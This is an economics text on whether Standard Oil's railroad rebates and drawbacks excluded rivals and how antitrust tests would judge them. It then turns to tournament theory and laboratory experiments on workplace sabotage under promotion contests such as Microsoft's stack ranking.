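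Drawbacks are harder to defend than rebates. Reksulak and Shughart suggest that Standard's large shipments lowered the average cost of carrying everyone's oil, and drawbacks gave Standard part of the benefit. Standard did not use this argument in court, where it mostly denied receiving drawbacks or called them warehouse fees. The Cato Institute defends rebates as a common practice among railroads, which had high fixed costs and needed steady traffic, but does not discuss drawbacks.

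Testimony from the time supports both sides. Frank Rockefeller, John's brother and a competitor, said that a freight agent refused him Standard's rate unless he shipped as much oil as Standard did, according to the chapter of Ida Tarbell's critical history of the company reproduced as Observatory's *Strengthening the Foundations*. The agent's condition sounds like an ordinary quantity discount, but once Standard had bought most of the other Cleveland refineries, no remaining rival in the city could meet it. Independents did sometimes get discounts. In April 1872 the Pennsylvania Railroad granted an agent's request for a rebate on another firm's crude oil, according to Tarbell's chapter in Observatory's *Laying the Foundations of a Trust*.

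Crane concludes that savings explain part of the rebates and drawbacks, and that the rest needs another explanation, probably an anticompetitive one. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls Granitz and Klein's theory the dominant one but says it does not adequately explain Standard's success. His subtitle, *Dominance Against Competing Cartels*, puts the focus on Standard's contest with rival cartels rather than on the railroads' cartel. Klein replied in the same journal issue and still described Standard as the hub of a conspiracy, the firm through which the others coordinated. Lamoreaux sides with Klein because she regards Priest's explanation as only somewhat different and his evidence as consistent with Granitz and Klein's analysis.

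### A legal test in two steps

Even if Standard raised its rivals' costs, this may not have harmed anyone else. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts first ask whether the conduct of a firm accused of shutting out competitors unavoidably and significantly raised their costs. If it did, courts would then ask whether this gave the firm the power to raise its own price above the competitive level.

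American courts had often condemned firms on less evidence. In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled against the International Salt Company, which leased salting machines to canners on condition that they used only its salt. The Court objected that these contracts closed a substantial market to other salt sellers. Two years later it ruled against Standard Oil of California, one of the companies created by the 1911 break-up, for requiring independent petrol stations to sell only its petrol. The government had to show that the contracts affected a substantial part of the trade, but not that competition had declined or probably would.

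Under Krattenmaker and Salop's test, the government would have had to prove more. Standard of California would have passed the first step if other petrol companies could reach drivers through different stations at no extra cost. If their costs rose, it would still have passed the second step if enough of them could expand when Standard raised its price.

For the original Standard Oil, the first question is easier to answer. A freight disadvantage of 50 cents a barrel is about 1.2 cents a gallon, a serious handicap when refined oil sold for less than 10 cents a gallon, as it did by the end of the 1870s. But the price had been about 25 cents at the start of the decade, and it fell much faster than prices in general. People at the time credited new oil fields. Cheaper crude cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in Granitz and Klein's own data, as Lamoreaux reports them, the margin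 between crude and refined oil also fell by about half.

Standard may have kept prices too high even as they fell, since they might have fallen further if its rivals had paid the same freight rates. If refined oil sold for 9 cents and would otherwise have sold for 8, buyers were paying a monopoly price even though they had paid 25 cents a few years before. No one can observe what the price would have been with equal freight rates. The periods when the railroad cartel collapsed are the closest substitute, which is why Granitz and Klein's finding about them matters so much.

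In 1911 the Supreme Court did not try to measure the harm to buyers. Lamoreaux notes that Chief Justice Edward White inferred an intent to monopolise from the methods Standard had used to exclude competitors, so he answered something close to the first question and left out the second. Krattenmaker and Salop allow that the second question may not need an answer when a buyer has organised a conspiracy among its suppliers to exclude the buyer's competitors. Granitz and Klein describe Standard doing almost exactly that.

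### Doubts about the theory

Ordinary competition harms rivals too. A firm with a better product takes customers from its competitors, who must then spread their fixed costs over fewer sales. While Standard was taking over oil refining, a few large meatpackers came to dominate their industry through innovations that made fresh meat cheaper and easier to get, and many small producers suffered. A court that asked only whether competitors' costs had gone up might have condemned the meatpackers. Krattenmaker and Salop's second question is meant to prevent that mistake, but the oil prices show that it can be hard to answer.

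A firm must also persuade its suppliers to give up business with its rivals. Suppose a refiner would earn 900 if it had a market to itself, but it and a rival would earn 400 each if they shared it. Excluding the rival is worth 500 to the first refiner, while the rival would pay up to 400 to stay. If only one railroad serves the market, the first refiner can outbid the rival. If there are three, the rival needs only one of them, so the first refiner would have to offer all three 400 each. That comes to 1,200, which is more than the 500 it would gain.

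This is a good reason to doubt many claims of exclusion, but it applies less to Granitz and Klein's. The railroads themselves wanted a cartel and needed someone to police it. Standard did not have to compensate them for lost competition among refiners, because its help let them charge more for freight. Sceptics could reasonably expect such bargains to be rare, since they require suppliers who gain from acting together and a customer large enough to enforce their agreement.

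Rivals can also respond. Oil producers defeated the South Improvement plan within months, and the Cato Institute notes that independent refiners quickly formed a cartel to negotiate with the railroads. Shippers could send oil by water in summer, and later by pipeline. But Standard bought most of Cleveland's refineries before the plan collapsed, and it later extended its control to pipelines. New competitors had reduced its share of refining to less than 70 per cent by 1911, about three decades after the peak. Krattenmaker and Salop warn against assuming that rivals can always protect themselves, and here the protection came too late for most of the original refiners.

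The remaining worry is that courts will punish efficient firms by mistake. Even Krattenmaker and Salop expected few claims of exclusion to survive their test. Suppose only 10 of every 100 accused firms have harmed competition, and courts judge four out of five cases correctly. The courts would condemn 8 of the 10 guilty firms and 18 of the 90 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the condemned firms would be innocent.

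Competitors may also bring weak cases on purpose, because a lawsuit raises the defendant's costs. The Cato Institute observes that complaints often come from the accused firm's rivals. It also notes that Tarbell's brother, who gave her information and checked her articles, was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's main competitors. His position was a reason to check the evidence, but the freight contracts were real. Some critics wanted courts to stop hearing almost all claims of exclusion. In the example, that would spare the 18 innocent firms but also let the 8 guilty ones go, and whether that would be better overall depends on how much harm each guilty firm would do. Krattenmaker and Salop preferred to keep the claims and require better proof.

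## Employee ranking at Microsoft and the theory of promotion contests

Until November 2013, managers at Microsoft had to grade their staff from 1 to 5 along a fixed curve. According to *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate* (Miller, 2013), the most disputed rule required each manager to name a small percentage of direct reports as underperformers. Even if the whole team had done well, the manager had to give someone a bad grade, so an employee could avoid it by making sure a colleague got it. Chowdhury and Gürtler list Microsoft first among their examples of sabotage.

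### What Microsoft's employees reported

Jack Welch, the chief executive of General Electric, had made forced ranking popular, and Ford and Conoco copied it too. Olson (2013), in *Microsoft, GE, and the futility of ranking employees*, describes the usual version. A manager puts about 10 per cent of employees at the bottom, 50 to 60 per cent in the middle and the rest at the top. The top group gets raises and promotions, while the bottom group usually lose a raise or bonus and sometimes their jobs. Brooks Holtom, a business professor whom Olson quotes, thinks this can help a firm shed weak employees, but only for a year or two. If 20 of a firm's 100 employees are weak and it replaces ten of them a year with good people, it has no weak employees left by the third year and has to dismiss ten good ones.

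One Microsoft engineer said that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts". Chowdhury and Gürtler quote this remark from a press article and add that employees withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead in the rankings. Stephen Toulouse, who had worked at Microsoft for 18 years, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the ranking had to be abolished. He complained that it hurt morale, because someone who worked 80-hour weeks and exceeded every target could still lose out to another member of the peer group. Another former employee disagreed in *I have a different view on stack ranking* (2013), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, and mocked the idea that nobody at Microsoft had liked the system.

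All this evidence is testimony. Nobody counted the acts of sabotage or compared ranked employees with similar unranked ones, and people who left angry may have been more willing to talk. Firms rarely record sabotage, and Chowdhury and Gürtler's 2015 literature survey found almost no field studies of it outside sport. The closest thing to a measurement in ordinary workplaces was Drago and Garvey's (1998) survey of Australian employees, which found that people help their colleagues less when their pay depends on relative performance. Helping less is milder than sabotage, but it serves the same purpose of keeping rivals' performance down.

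Lisa Brummel, Microsoft's head of human resources, abolished both the curve and the ratings in an email to all employees, which GeekWire published. She gave teamwork as her reason and did not mention sabotage. Managers gave her a standing ovation when they heard the news at an internal presentation. Many other companies had already dropped forced ranking; Olson cites a 2011 survey in which 14 per cent of companies used it, down from 42 per cent earlier. Performance-based firings have since returned at Microsoft, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, but a firm can fire people for poor work without setting a quota in advance.

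### Why a smaller prize gap can be better

Personnel managers often defend narrow pay differences as good for harmony. Lazear did not find this obvious, because narrow differences may annoy the better workers. He defended them instead because they reduce sabotage. A simple version of his model, close to one in Tachibanaki and Takeuchi's *Treatment of Hawks and Doves* (2004), shows how much a firm should narrow pay differences.

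Two equally able workers compete for a promotion. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s, and

worker's output = own e − rival's s + luck

Effort e costs the worker e²/2, and sabotage s costs ks²/2. Each further unit costs more than the last, about e for effort and ks for sabotage. If k is 4, sabotage costs four times as much as the same amount of effort. The number k reflects the worker's conscience as well as the work involved and the risk of punishment, and it can be low. Amegashie repeats a story from John Dvorak, a computer magazine editor, about a friend who won promotion after breaking into the office messaging system, reading all the memos and tampering with appointment calendars.

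The worker with the higher output wins, so a unit of sabotage gains as much ground as a unit of effort. Let m be the prize gap multiplied by the chance that one more unit of output decides the contest. If the winner gets 40 more than the loser, and one more unit raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, m is 1. Each worker keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost as much as it gains, and does the same with sabotage. Therefore

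e = m

s = m / k

A larger prize gap raises both. Since the workers are alike, their sabotage cancels out and each still has an even chance of winning.

The surplus per worker is output minus the costs of effort and sabotage. The prizes don't enter the sum because they only move money between the firm and its workers.

surplus = m − m/k − m²/2 − m²/(2k)

This is highest when

m = (k − 1) / (k + 1)

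With k at 4, the best m is 0.6.

| Per worker | No sabotage possible, m = 1 | k = 4, m = 1 | k = 4, m = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effort | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Output | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Cost of sabotage | 0 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Surplus | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

If sabotage is impossible, the firm should set m at 1, because workers then add effort until the last unit costs what it is worth. If sabotage is possible, cutting m from 1 to 0.6 (for instance, by reducing the prize gap from 40 to 24) nearly doubles the surplus.

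When k is 4, workers commit one unit of sabotage for every four of effort whatever the gap, so a smaller gap reduces both in the same proportion. The firm gains because it loses less from the lower effort than it saves from the lower sabotage. Close to m = 1, a unit of effort is worth 1 and costs almost 1, so the firm loses little by giving it up. Each unit of sabotage it prevents saves a whole unit of output, plus the cost of committing it. Output still falls, from 0.75 to 0.45, so a firm that looked only at output would keep the larger gap. It would then have to pay higher wages to attract workers, because the contest would cost them more.

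If k is 1 or less, workers commit at least as much sabotage as effort, so output is zero or negative at any prize gap and no tournament is worth running.

How dangerous a tournament is depends on both the prize gap and how much one more unit of output changes the chance of winning. A gap of 400 gives the same m as a gap of 40 if luck matters more and makes an extra unit of output one-tenth as likely to decide the winner. A firm with a very large top salary may therefore see little sabotage if nobody can do much to influence who gets it.

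The amount of sabotage also depends on the shape of the cost function. With squared costs, the first bit of sabotage costs almost nothing, so every contestant commits some. In Amegashie's 2012 model, contestants sabotage a rival by raising the rival's cost of effort, and nobody does so until the prize passes a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a larger prize increases sabotage but not effort. An employer who knew the threshold could therefore cut the prize back to it without losing any effort, which is a much better trade-off than the one in the table.

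All these models assume that the firm wants the effort its employees make. Olson reports that forced ranking leads people to spend time networking and currying favour. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that if an employee competes mainly by flattering the boss, colleagues who undermine that employee may even help the firm, because they make flattery less rewarding.

### The number of rivals

A worker with only one rival gets the full benefit of harming that rival, but in a larger contest most of the benefit goes to the other competitors. If five equally good people want one promotion and one of them sabotages a colleague, the other four share the victim's lost chance of winning, so the saboteur gets only a quarter of it. Producing one more unit would have improved the saboteur's position against all four rivals. With N such workers competing for a single prize, taking a unit off one rival's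 output is therefore worth 1/(N − 1) as much as adding a unit to one's own.

Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, prove that with three contestants, a unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by as much as the combined effect of a unit of sabotage against each rival. Konrad (2000), who studied lobbying in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because sabotaging one rival also helps the others.

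Whether a worker commits less sabotage in total depends on what it costs to attack several people. If the cost depends on the total, so that an hour spent undermining one colleague makes the next hour more expensive whoever the target is, then

total sabotage = m / (k(N − 1))

If each target has a separate squared cost, a worker attacks each colleague less but attacks more colleagues. The sabotage per target is m/(k(N − 1)), and with N − 1 targets the total is m/k, however many workers compete. With m at 1 and k at 4, the amounts are:

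| Workers competing | Gain from harming one rival, compared with the same gain in own output | Total sabotage per worker if the cost depends on the total | Total sabotage per worker if each target has a separate cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1/10 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The falling column probably fits ruining a colleague's project better, because that takes time. Withholding information, as happened at Microsoft, could be closer to the constant column, since it is easy to keep a small fact from each of ten colleagues and hard for any of them to prove it. If a single act harms everyone else, as when an engineer hides a document the whole team needs, the saboteur gains on all rivals at once, and adding more rivals doesn't discourage the act. The table also holds m fixed, but in a larger contest one more unit of output may decide the winner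 less often, and the firm would then need a bigger prize gap to get the same effort.

Microsoft's rule about direct reports kept each comparison group small and made people compete with the colleagues they worked with most closely. In the survey Olson cites, about 57 per cent of organisations instead adjusted pay and performance ratings across the entire organisation. An employee who competes with thousands of people gains almost nothing by harming a close colleague.

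### Distance, temperament and outsiders

Lazear also advised firms to keep competitors in separate places, because it is harder to interfere with someone in another city. In the model, distance raises k. If k rises from 4 to 9, the best m goes up from 0.6 to 0.8 and the surplus from 0.225 to about 0.36, so a firm that separates rivals can offer a larger prize gap. Lazear's example was AT&T, the American telephone company, which before its break-up usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries. Amegashie explains that sabotage seemed more common when the candidates all worked at head office.

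Separation has disadvantages that the example leaves out. People who cannot access each other's work cannot help with it either. Their results also depend less on shared luck. The heads of two regional subsidiaries, for example, face different local economies, so comparing their results removes less of the effect of luck.

Temperament also affects k. Lazear distinguished aggressive "hawks" from cooperative "doves", and Tachibanaki and Takeuchi added the two types to the model. In their version, hawks find a unit of sabotage easier than a unit of effort, while doves find effort easier. If the easier activity is half as burdensome as the other and m is 0.5, hawks choose 0.5 units of effort and 1 of sabotage, and doves do the reverse. Two competing hawks each have an output of −0.5, because each destroys more than the other makes. Two doves produce 0.5 each. A hawk and a dove produce nothing,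 because each one's sabotage cancels the other's effort.

Sorting these people by temperament lets the firm keep the tournament for the doves and pay the hawks only for their own results. Sorting alone does not raise total output, since two mixed pairs produce a total of zero, and so do a pair of hawks and a pair of doves. Lazear found that workers have no incentive to choose the contest designed for their type, so the firm has to sort them itself, and personality tests are far from perfect. Amegashie adds that where people rise by winning tournaments, hawks will tend to fill the top jobs. Bonuses for a manager's own results may therefore suit senior management better than relative pay.

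Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for signs that firms act on this, using a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees in five large Japanese industries. They found that among employees in their thirties, industries with more hawks had smaller pay differences (a correlation of −0.51), and concluded that large firms narrow pay to restrain young hawks. The evidence is weak, because a correlation of that size across only five industries could easily be chance, and among employees in their forties it was +0.71. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi also classified employees as hawks partly for expecting to be promoted, which shows ambition but not necessarily a willingness to harm anyone.

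A firm that cannot separate its workers can let outsiders compete with them. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2005 model by Kong-Pin Chen in which the firm considers external candidates if its own workers perform poorly. Insiders can sabotage each other but not the outsider, so sabotage helps an insider only against colleagues, while effort helps against everyone. Suppose two insiders would each produce 10 and the best outsider 9. Without sabotage, one of the insiders gets the job. If each insider cuts the other's output by 2, both finish with 8 and the outsider gets it.

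By the rule about the number of rivals, adding an outsider as good as the two insiders halves the value of harming a colleague, because three people are now competing instead of two. With m at 1 and k at 4, sabotage falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But insiders then have a smaller chance of promotion, and the firm may end up with someone who doesn't know its business. Colleagues also can't sabotage a fixed performance standard. Olson found that companies that gave up forced ranking were letting managers measure employees against company-wide standards instead of against their peers in a small section.

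### Several prizes and confiscated prizes

When only the winner gets a prize, contestants usually target the strongest competitor. In newer work, Huang and colleagues study what happens among three contestants of different ability when the firm rewards more than one place or punishes only the last. When second place pays no more than third, a contestant does best to sabotage the stronger opponent. When the first two places pay the same and only the last pays less, a contestant does best, under their assumptions about luck, to sabotage the weaker opponent, because beating one person is enough to avoid last place.

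Suppose three workers would produce 12, 11 and 10 without sabotage, and each can reduce one rival's output by one unit. With a single prize, the two weaker workers attack the best, and the best attacks the second. All three finish with 10, so the firm can no longer tell who is best. With a penalty for coming last, the two stronger workers attack the weakest, and the weakest attacks the second. They finish with 12, 10 and 8. Total output is 30 in both cases, but with the penalty the most able worker comes first. Huang and colleagues conclude that several prizes can help a firm promote the right person even though workers still sabotage each other.

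A rule that singles out the bottom 10 per cent resembles a last-place penalty. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that such a penalty makes very able people more willing to take part, which is a defence of sorts for forced ranking. But Microsoft's system also gave bonuses and promotions to those at the top, so employees had reasons to sabotage colleagues above them as well as below. Someone who looks weak only because they are new to a job may also attract sabotage, and then have to leave because of the poor results it causes.

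Firms can also punish sabotage directly. In the two-worker model with m = 0.6, if each unit of sabotage carries an expected fine of 0.6, even the first unit is not worth committing. Sabotage stops, and the surplus rises from 0.225 to 0.42. In many contests, however, the heaviest penalty available is to take back the prize, which does not deter someone who expects to lose anyway.

In a model of cheating by Curry and Mongrain (2009), which Chowdhury and Gürtler apply to sabotage, the organiser can improve this penalty by giving the confiscated prize to another contestant. If the prize gap is 40 and a winner who committed sabotage has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, an honest runner-up gains 10 on average. A runner-up who also committed sabotage, with a separate 25 per cent chance of being caught, gains only 7.5 on average, so the penalty now reduces what a saboteur can expect even after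 losing. But the rule also gives a runner-up a reason to accuse the winner falsely, so it works only if the firm investigates accusations carefully.

### Pay decided after the work

Drago and Turnbull, cited by Chowdhury and Gürtler, proposed that firms with a serious sabotage problem give up tournaments and motivate people in other ways. An obvious alternative is a bonus for the whole team's success, which lets everyone gain when colleagues do well but doesn't always remove the incentive for sabotage. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) shows that workers can still gain from sabotage if the employer decides how to divide the bonus after seeing how capable each person seems.

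In one numerical version of their model, two equally capable scientists work on a project worth 90 to its owner and receive bonuses only if it succeeds. The owner does best by offering each a bonus of 15, which gives the project a 50 per cent chance of success. If the first scientist secretly doubles the second's costs, perhaps by holding back research findings, the owner relies more on the first, who now has lower costs than the second. The owner then does best by offering 20 to the first and 10 to the second. The chance of success falls to 43 per cent, but the first scientist's expected profit rises from 6.25 to 6.74. If each doubles the other's costs, both bonuses return to 15, the chance of success falls to 35 per cent and each scientist's expected profit is 4.42.

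Bose and colleagues find that promising equal pay removes this motive, even if the owner does not set the amount in advance. With equal bonuses, doubling the other scientist's costs would leave the first one's bonus at 15 and cut the expected profit from 6.25 to 5.15, because the project would be less likely to succeed. The promise is costly when people differ greatly in ability, because the owner can no longer pay the more productive scientist more. Their result supports narrower pay differences even where there is no tournament.

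Microsoft's replacement for the curve left managers free to divide raises and bonuses within a fixed budget. More money for one employee therefore still meant less for the others, and managers still decided the amounts after the work was done. Brummel did change what managers were supposed to reward. Her email told employees that reviews would count how they used other people's ideas and what they contributed to others' success, which gives people a reason to help if managers can see who helped. But she also assured employees that those with the greatest impact would continue to receive "truly great compensation".

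## Laboratory tournaments with a sabotage option

People who sabotage a colleague usually hide it, so the evidence from Microsoft consists of anecdotes. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the pay rules and record every harmful choice. They can also change one rule at a time, such as the prize gap, and see whether sabotage increases.

### Sabotage as a number on a screen

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested Lazear's prediction that a larger prize gap produces more effort and more sabotage. In their experiment, 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt played 30 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of one employer and three workers. In each round the employer set the workers' total pay at 300 or 600 Talers (200 Talers were worth a euro) and chose a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 Talers, which was how much more the worker with the highest output would get than each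 of the other two.

Each worker then chose two numbers, effort from 0 to 100 and sabotage from 0 to 50. Each unit of effort added one unit to the worker's own output, and each unit of sabotage took one unit off the output of every rival. Effort e cost e²/70 Talers. Sabotage s cost more, s²/20 Talers, because a real saboteur also has to hide the damage. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each worker's output to represent luck. In most groups the instructions used neutral words, referring to players of two types and to numbers A and B.

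Luck ranged over 120 units, so one more unit of output raised a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. With a prize gap of 96 Talers, that was worth 0.8 Talers. A worker who cared only about money would therefore raise effort to 28, where the next unit cost 0.8 Talers, and raise sabotage to 8. Each worker's expected output would be 12, because sabotage by the two rivals would subtract 8 each from the 28 units of effort.

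The table compares these predictions with choices calculated from Harbring and Irlenbusch's regression estimates. The calculated choices are for a group with neutral instructions and the lower wage total, halfway through the 30 rounds.

| Prize gap | Effort: predicted | Effort: actual | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: actual | Output: predicted | Output: actual |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
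| 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 48 | 14 | 28 | 4 | 9.4 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 96 | 28 | 34 | 8 | 10.4 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 38 | 12 | 11.4 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 42 | 16 | 13.2 | 24 | 15.2 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as Lazear predicted, but more slowly than the theory implies. Each extra Taler in the gap raised effort by 0.110 units instead of the predicted 0.292, and sabotage by 0.041 instead of 0.083.

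Most of the increase in sabotage came from introducing a pay gap, rather than from widening it. Moving from equal pay to the smallest gap, 48, raised sabotage by more than 4 units, while quadrupling the gap to 192 added less than 4 more. In Lazear's model, cutting the gap from 192 to 48 removes three-quarters of the sabotage, and equal pay removes all of it. In the laboratory, the same cut would have removed less than a third, and equal pay about three-fifths.

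The case for abolishing pay gaps depends on whose costs one counts. Each unit of output was worth 3 Talers to the employer. After subtracting the workers' own costs, output was worth roughly 24 Talers per worker under equal pay and only about 12 with the largest gap. But the employer, who did not bear those costs, earned about 47 Talers a round with the largest gap and 5 under equal pay. These workers could not quit, so the employer did not have to pay them more for taking part.

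Workers who were paid more in total, with the same prize gap, put in about 9 more units of effort but did not reduce their sabotage. If they cared only about money, the higher total should have made no difference. Harbring and Irlenbusch's explanation is that extra effort both rewards a generous employer and improves the worker's chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would reward the employer but lower that chance. The extra output was worth about 71 Talers to the employer, whose share of the higher wages was 90.

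Employers seem to have anticipated sabotage. They offered a tournament in about 85 per cent of rounds in groups where workers could choose only effort, compared with 59 per cent where sabotage was possible. Falk, Fehr and Huffman found something similar in a 2008 experiment that Harbring and Irlenbusch summarise. Each of two workers could either destroy all of the other's output or leave it alone. Employers chose smaller prize gaps when workers had this option, and workers destroyed output less often when the gap was small.

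Harbring and Irlenbusch also let some groups send text messages that all four members could read. Sabotage dropped from an average of 9.5 units to 4.4, effort rose from 34 to 44, and output more than doubled. The employers in these groups offered equal pay in 60 per cent of rounds, usually at the higher wage, and the workers reciprocated. The effect of the messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when people no longer expected to meet again.

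### Why the number of competitors made no difference

In two earlier experiments (2005 and 2008), Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of competitors and found almost no effect on behaviour. Konrad's argument that sabotage is a problem in small groups applies when a saboteur has to pick one victim. In these experiments, a single act harmed every rival, so a unit of sabotage improved a worker's position exactly as much as a unit of effort.

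When luck is spread evenly over a range of 120, one more unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning a single prize by 1/120, whether two people compete or ten. The theory therefore predicts the same effort and the same sabotage from each worker in groups of any size, as long as taking part remains worthwhile.

Sabotage does more damage to each worker in a larger group, though, because each has more attackers. With the predicted effort of 28 and sabotage of 8 against each rival, each worker produces 20 units in a group of two, 12 in a group of three and −4 in a group of five. An employer who enlarged the group to discourage sabotage would make matters worse if the typical act of sabotage harmed the whole team.

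### Counting a rival's envelopes

Choosing a number is not much like work, and few employees can reduce everyone else's output at will, so Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, gave 160 students a clerical job. For 30 minutes, in groups of eight, they filled in form letters, printed them, addressed envelopes by hand and put the letters inside. Each letter took between 60 and 90 seconds. Afterwards everyone walked round the room, counted the envelopes in each of the other seven boxes, and graded one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. To find out who had lied, the experimenters hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the results, to count and grade all the envelopes again.

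Under the piece rate, students earned a dollar for each finished envelope, adjusted for quality, so two envelopes graded 0.5 counted as one. In the tournament, the student with the highest adjusted output also received a $25 bonus. In one version of the tournament, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on the average of the supervisor's and the seven rivals' assessments, so a student could win by marking the others down.

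| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor decides | Tournament, rivals' assessments count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted output according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted output according to rivals | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted, rivals credited one another with about a fifth less output than the letter carrier did. A student who wanted only to win the bonus would have reported that all seven rivals had produced nothing, but students reported zero in only nine of about 280 counts. Nearly half the counts were correct. Students systematically undercounted only when the rival had produced more than they had, and they reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of about three.

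Lying about quality was more common than lying about the count. Even when a rival had finished as many envelopes as they had, students graded that rival's work about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier's assessment would predict. Carpenter and colleagues had expected students to be more comfortable giving a low grade for handwriting, which is a matter of opinion, than reporting a false count, which is plainly a lie.

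When rivals' assessments counted, students finished 2.5 fewer envelopes than in the tournament with an honest judge, and fewer than under the piece rate, even though the false assessments destroyed no envelopes. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to discouragement. Only 60 per cent of these students said they had expected an accurate report, compared with almost everyone in the other groups. Those who had expected one produced nearly five more good envelopes than those who had not. Once the calculation allowed for students' expectations, the tournament with biased judges no longer reduced output.

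The students answered that question at the end, however, after they had all inspected one another's boxes, so some may have adjusted their memories to excuse poor work or their own false reports. The explanation for the drop in output depends on their answers, but the drop itself does not, because the experimenters caused it by changing who judged the work.

Rivals also marked each other down by almost one envelope in the tournament where their assessments had no effect on pay. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this as an emotional response to competition and estimate that it accounts for 47 per cent of the bias in the other tournament. That share is uncertain, because a markdown at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The tournament without sabotage produced about nine more good envelopes per group for the $25 bonus, and the employer also had to pay a dollar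 for each of them. The extra output would have covered its cost only if an envelope sold for about $3.67 or more.

### Attacks on the leader

The students undercounted the output of rivals who were ahead of them, as the theory of single-prize contests predicts. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to a 1954 analysis of three-person duels, in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at that person first. Kong-Pin Chen (2003) and Johannes Münster (2007), among others, applied the same reasoning to sabotage.

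A contestant must outproduce every rival to win. Suppose you expect to produce 16 units, one rival expects 18 and the other 7, and luck can add or subtract up to 4. The weaker rival will finish with at most 11 and you with at least 12, so sabotaging that rival gains you nothing. Taking a unit off the stronger rival raises your chance of winning. The weaker rival has no chance and should sabotage nobody. If luck could add or subtract up to 10, the weaker rival might beat you and would also be worth sabotaging, though less so than the stronger one.

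Münster pointed out that the most talented people may respond to the threat of sabotage by staying out of the contest. The organiser is then left with mediocre contestants, which is especially harmful in a contest for the best invention. Male bowerbirds, which build decorated structures of twigs to attract mates, face a similar hazard. When a researcher added unusually large numbers of berries to some of these structures, other males destroyed those structures more often.

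Contestants who cannot stay out of a tournament can still hold back to avoid being sabotaged. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) analyses three players who compete over two rounds. In the last round, the others sabotage whoever is ahead if the leader is still within reach. Players who foresee this have little reason to get ahead. If all three start level, the model predicts that nobody will work or commit sabotage in the first round.

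Suppose one of three players leads the other two by 6 units after the first round, and each player can then take a total of 4 units off the others. Both followers attack the leader, who loses 8, while the leader takes 2 off each of them. All three end level, so the leader has gained nothing from the early work. If no one knows who is ahead, each player has no reason to prefer one target and takes 2 units off each of the others. Everyone loses 4, and the leader keeps the whole lead of 6. The total damage is the same in both cases, but working hard in the first round gives a player an advantage only when no one knows who is ahead.

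Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, tested this reasoning in three-person contests. Players who led at the start of the final round were sabotaged more, and the prospect of this reduced effort in the early stages. When the experimenters concealed the interim results, players worked harder. An employer could easily do the same by not publishing a running ranking before a promotion decision.

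The strongest competitor is not always the best target. Gürtler and Münster find that when players differ in ability, they may concentrate their first-round attacks on the weakest to knock that player out. Amegashie and Runkel (2007) show that in a knockout contest with two semi-finals, the best player may help the weaker contestant in the other semi-final, because that contestant would be easier to beat in the final. Both exceptions fit the usual logic that saboteurs attack whoever could keep them from winning, since in a contest with several stages that may be someone they have not met yet.

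Better players also seem to attract more sabotage when there is only one possible target. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found this pattern in two-person contests in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*. Weak players may rely more on harming their opponent because they gain less from honest effort.

### Paying for rank when there is no prize

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, removed the prize money that all the tournaments above offered to the winner. They paid 585 students in Rennes and Lyon a flat euro per round to decode numbers into letters, over ten rounds of two minutes each. The task was deliberately tedious, and students could stop whenever they liked, read the magazines in their cubicles and still receive their euro.

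Students who learned only their own score solved an average of 23.2 items a round. Students who also saw how they ranked in a group of three solved 28.8, although rank had no effect on their pay. A third set of students saw their rank and could then try to lower a rival's rank by paying 5 cents for each unit they took off that rival's score, up to 20 units per rival. The victim saw the lower score but never learned who was responsible. The experimenters formed new groups in every round and showed students how often their new groupmates had come first and last in earlier rounds.

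About 7 per cent of students paid to harm someone in a given round, and 35 per cent did so at least once in ten rounds. Saboteurs spent about a fifth of their wage for the round on harming others. In another version of the experiment, the computer gave the best performer in each group a picture of a gold medal and the worst a picture of a donkey hat. The share of students who harmed someone in a given round doubled to 14 per cent, and 51 per cent did so at least once.

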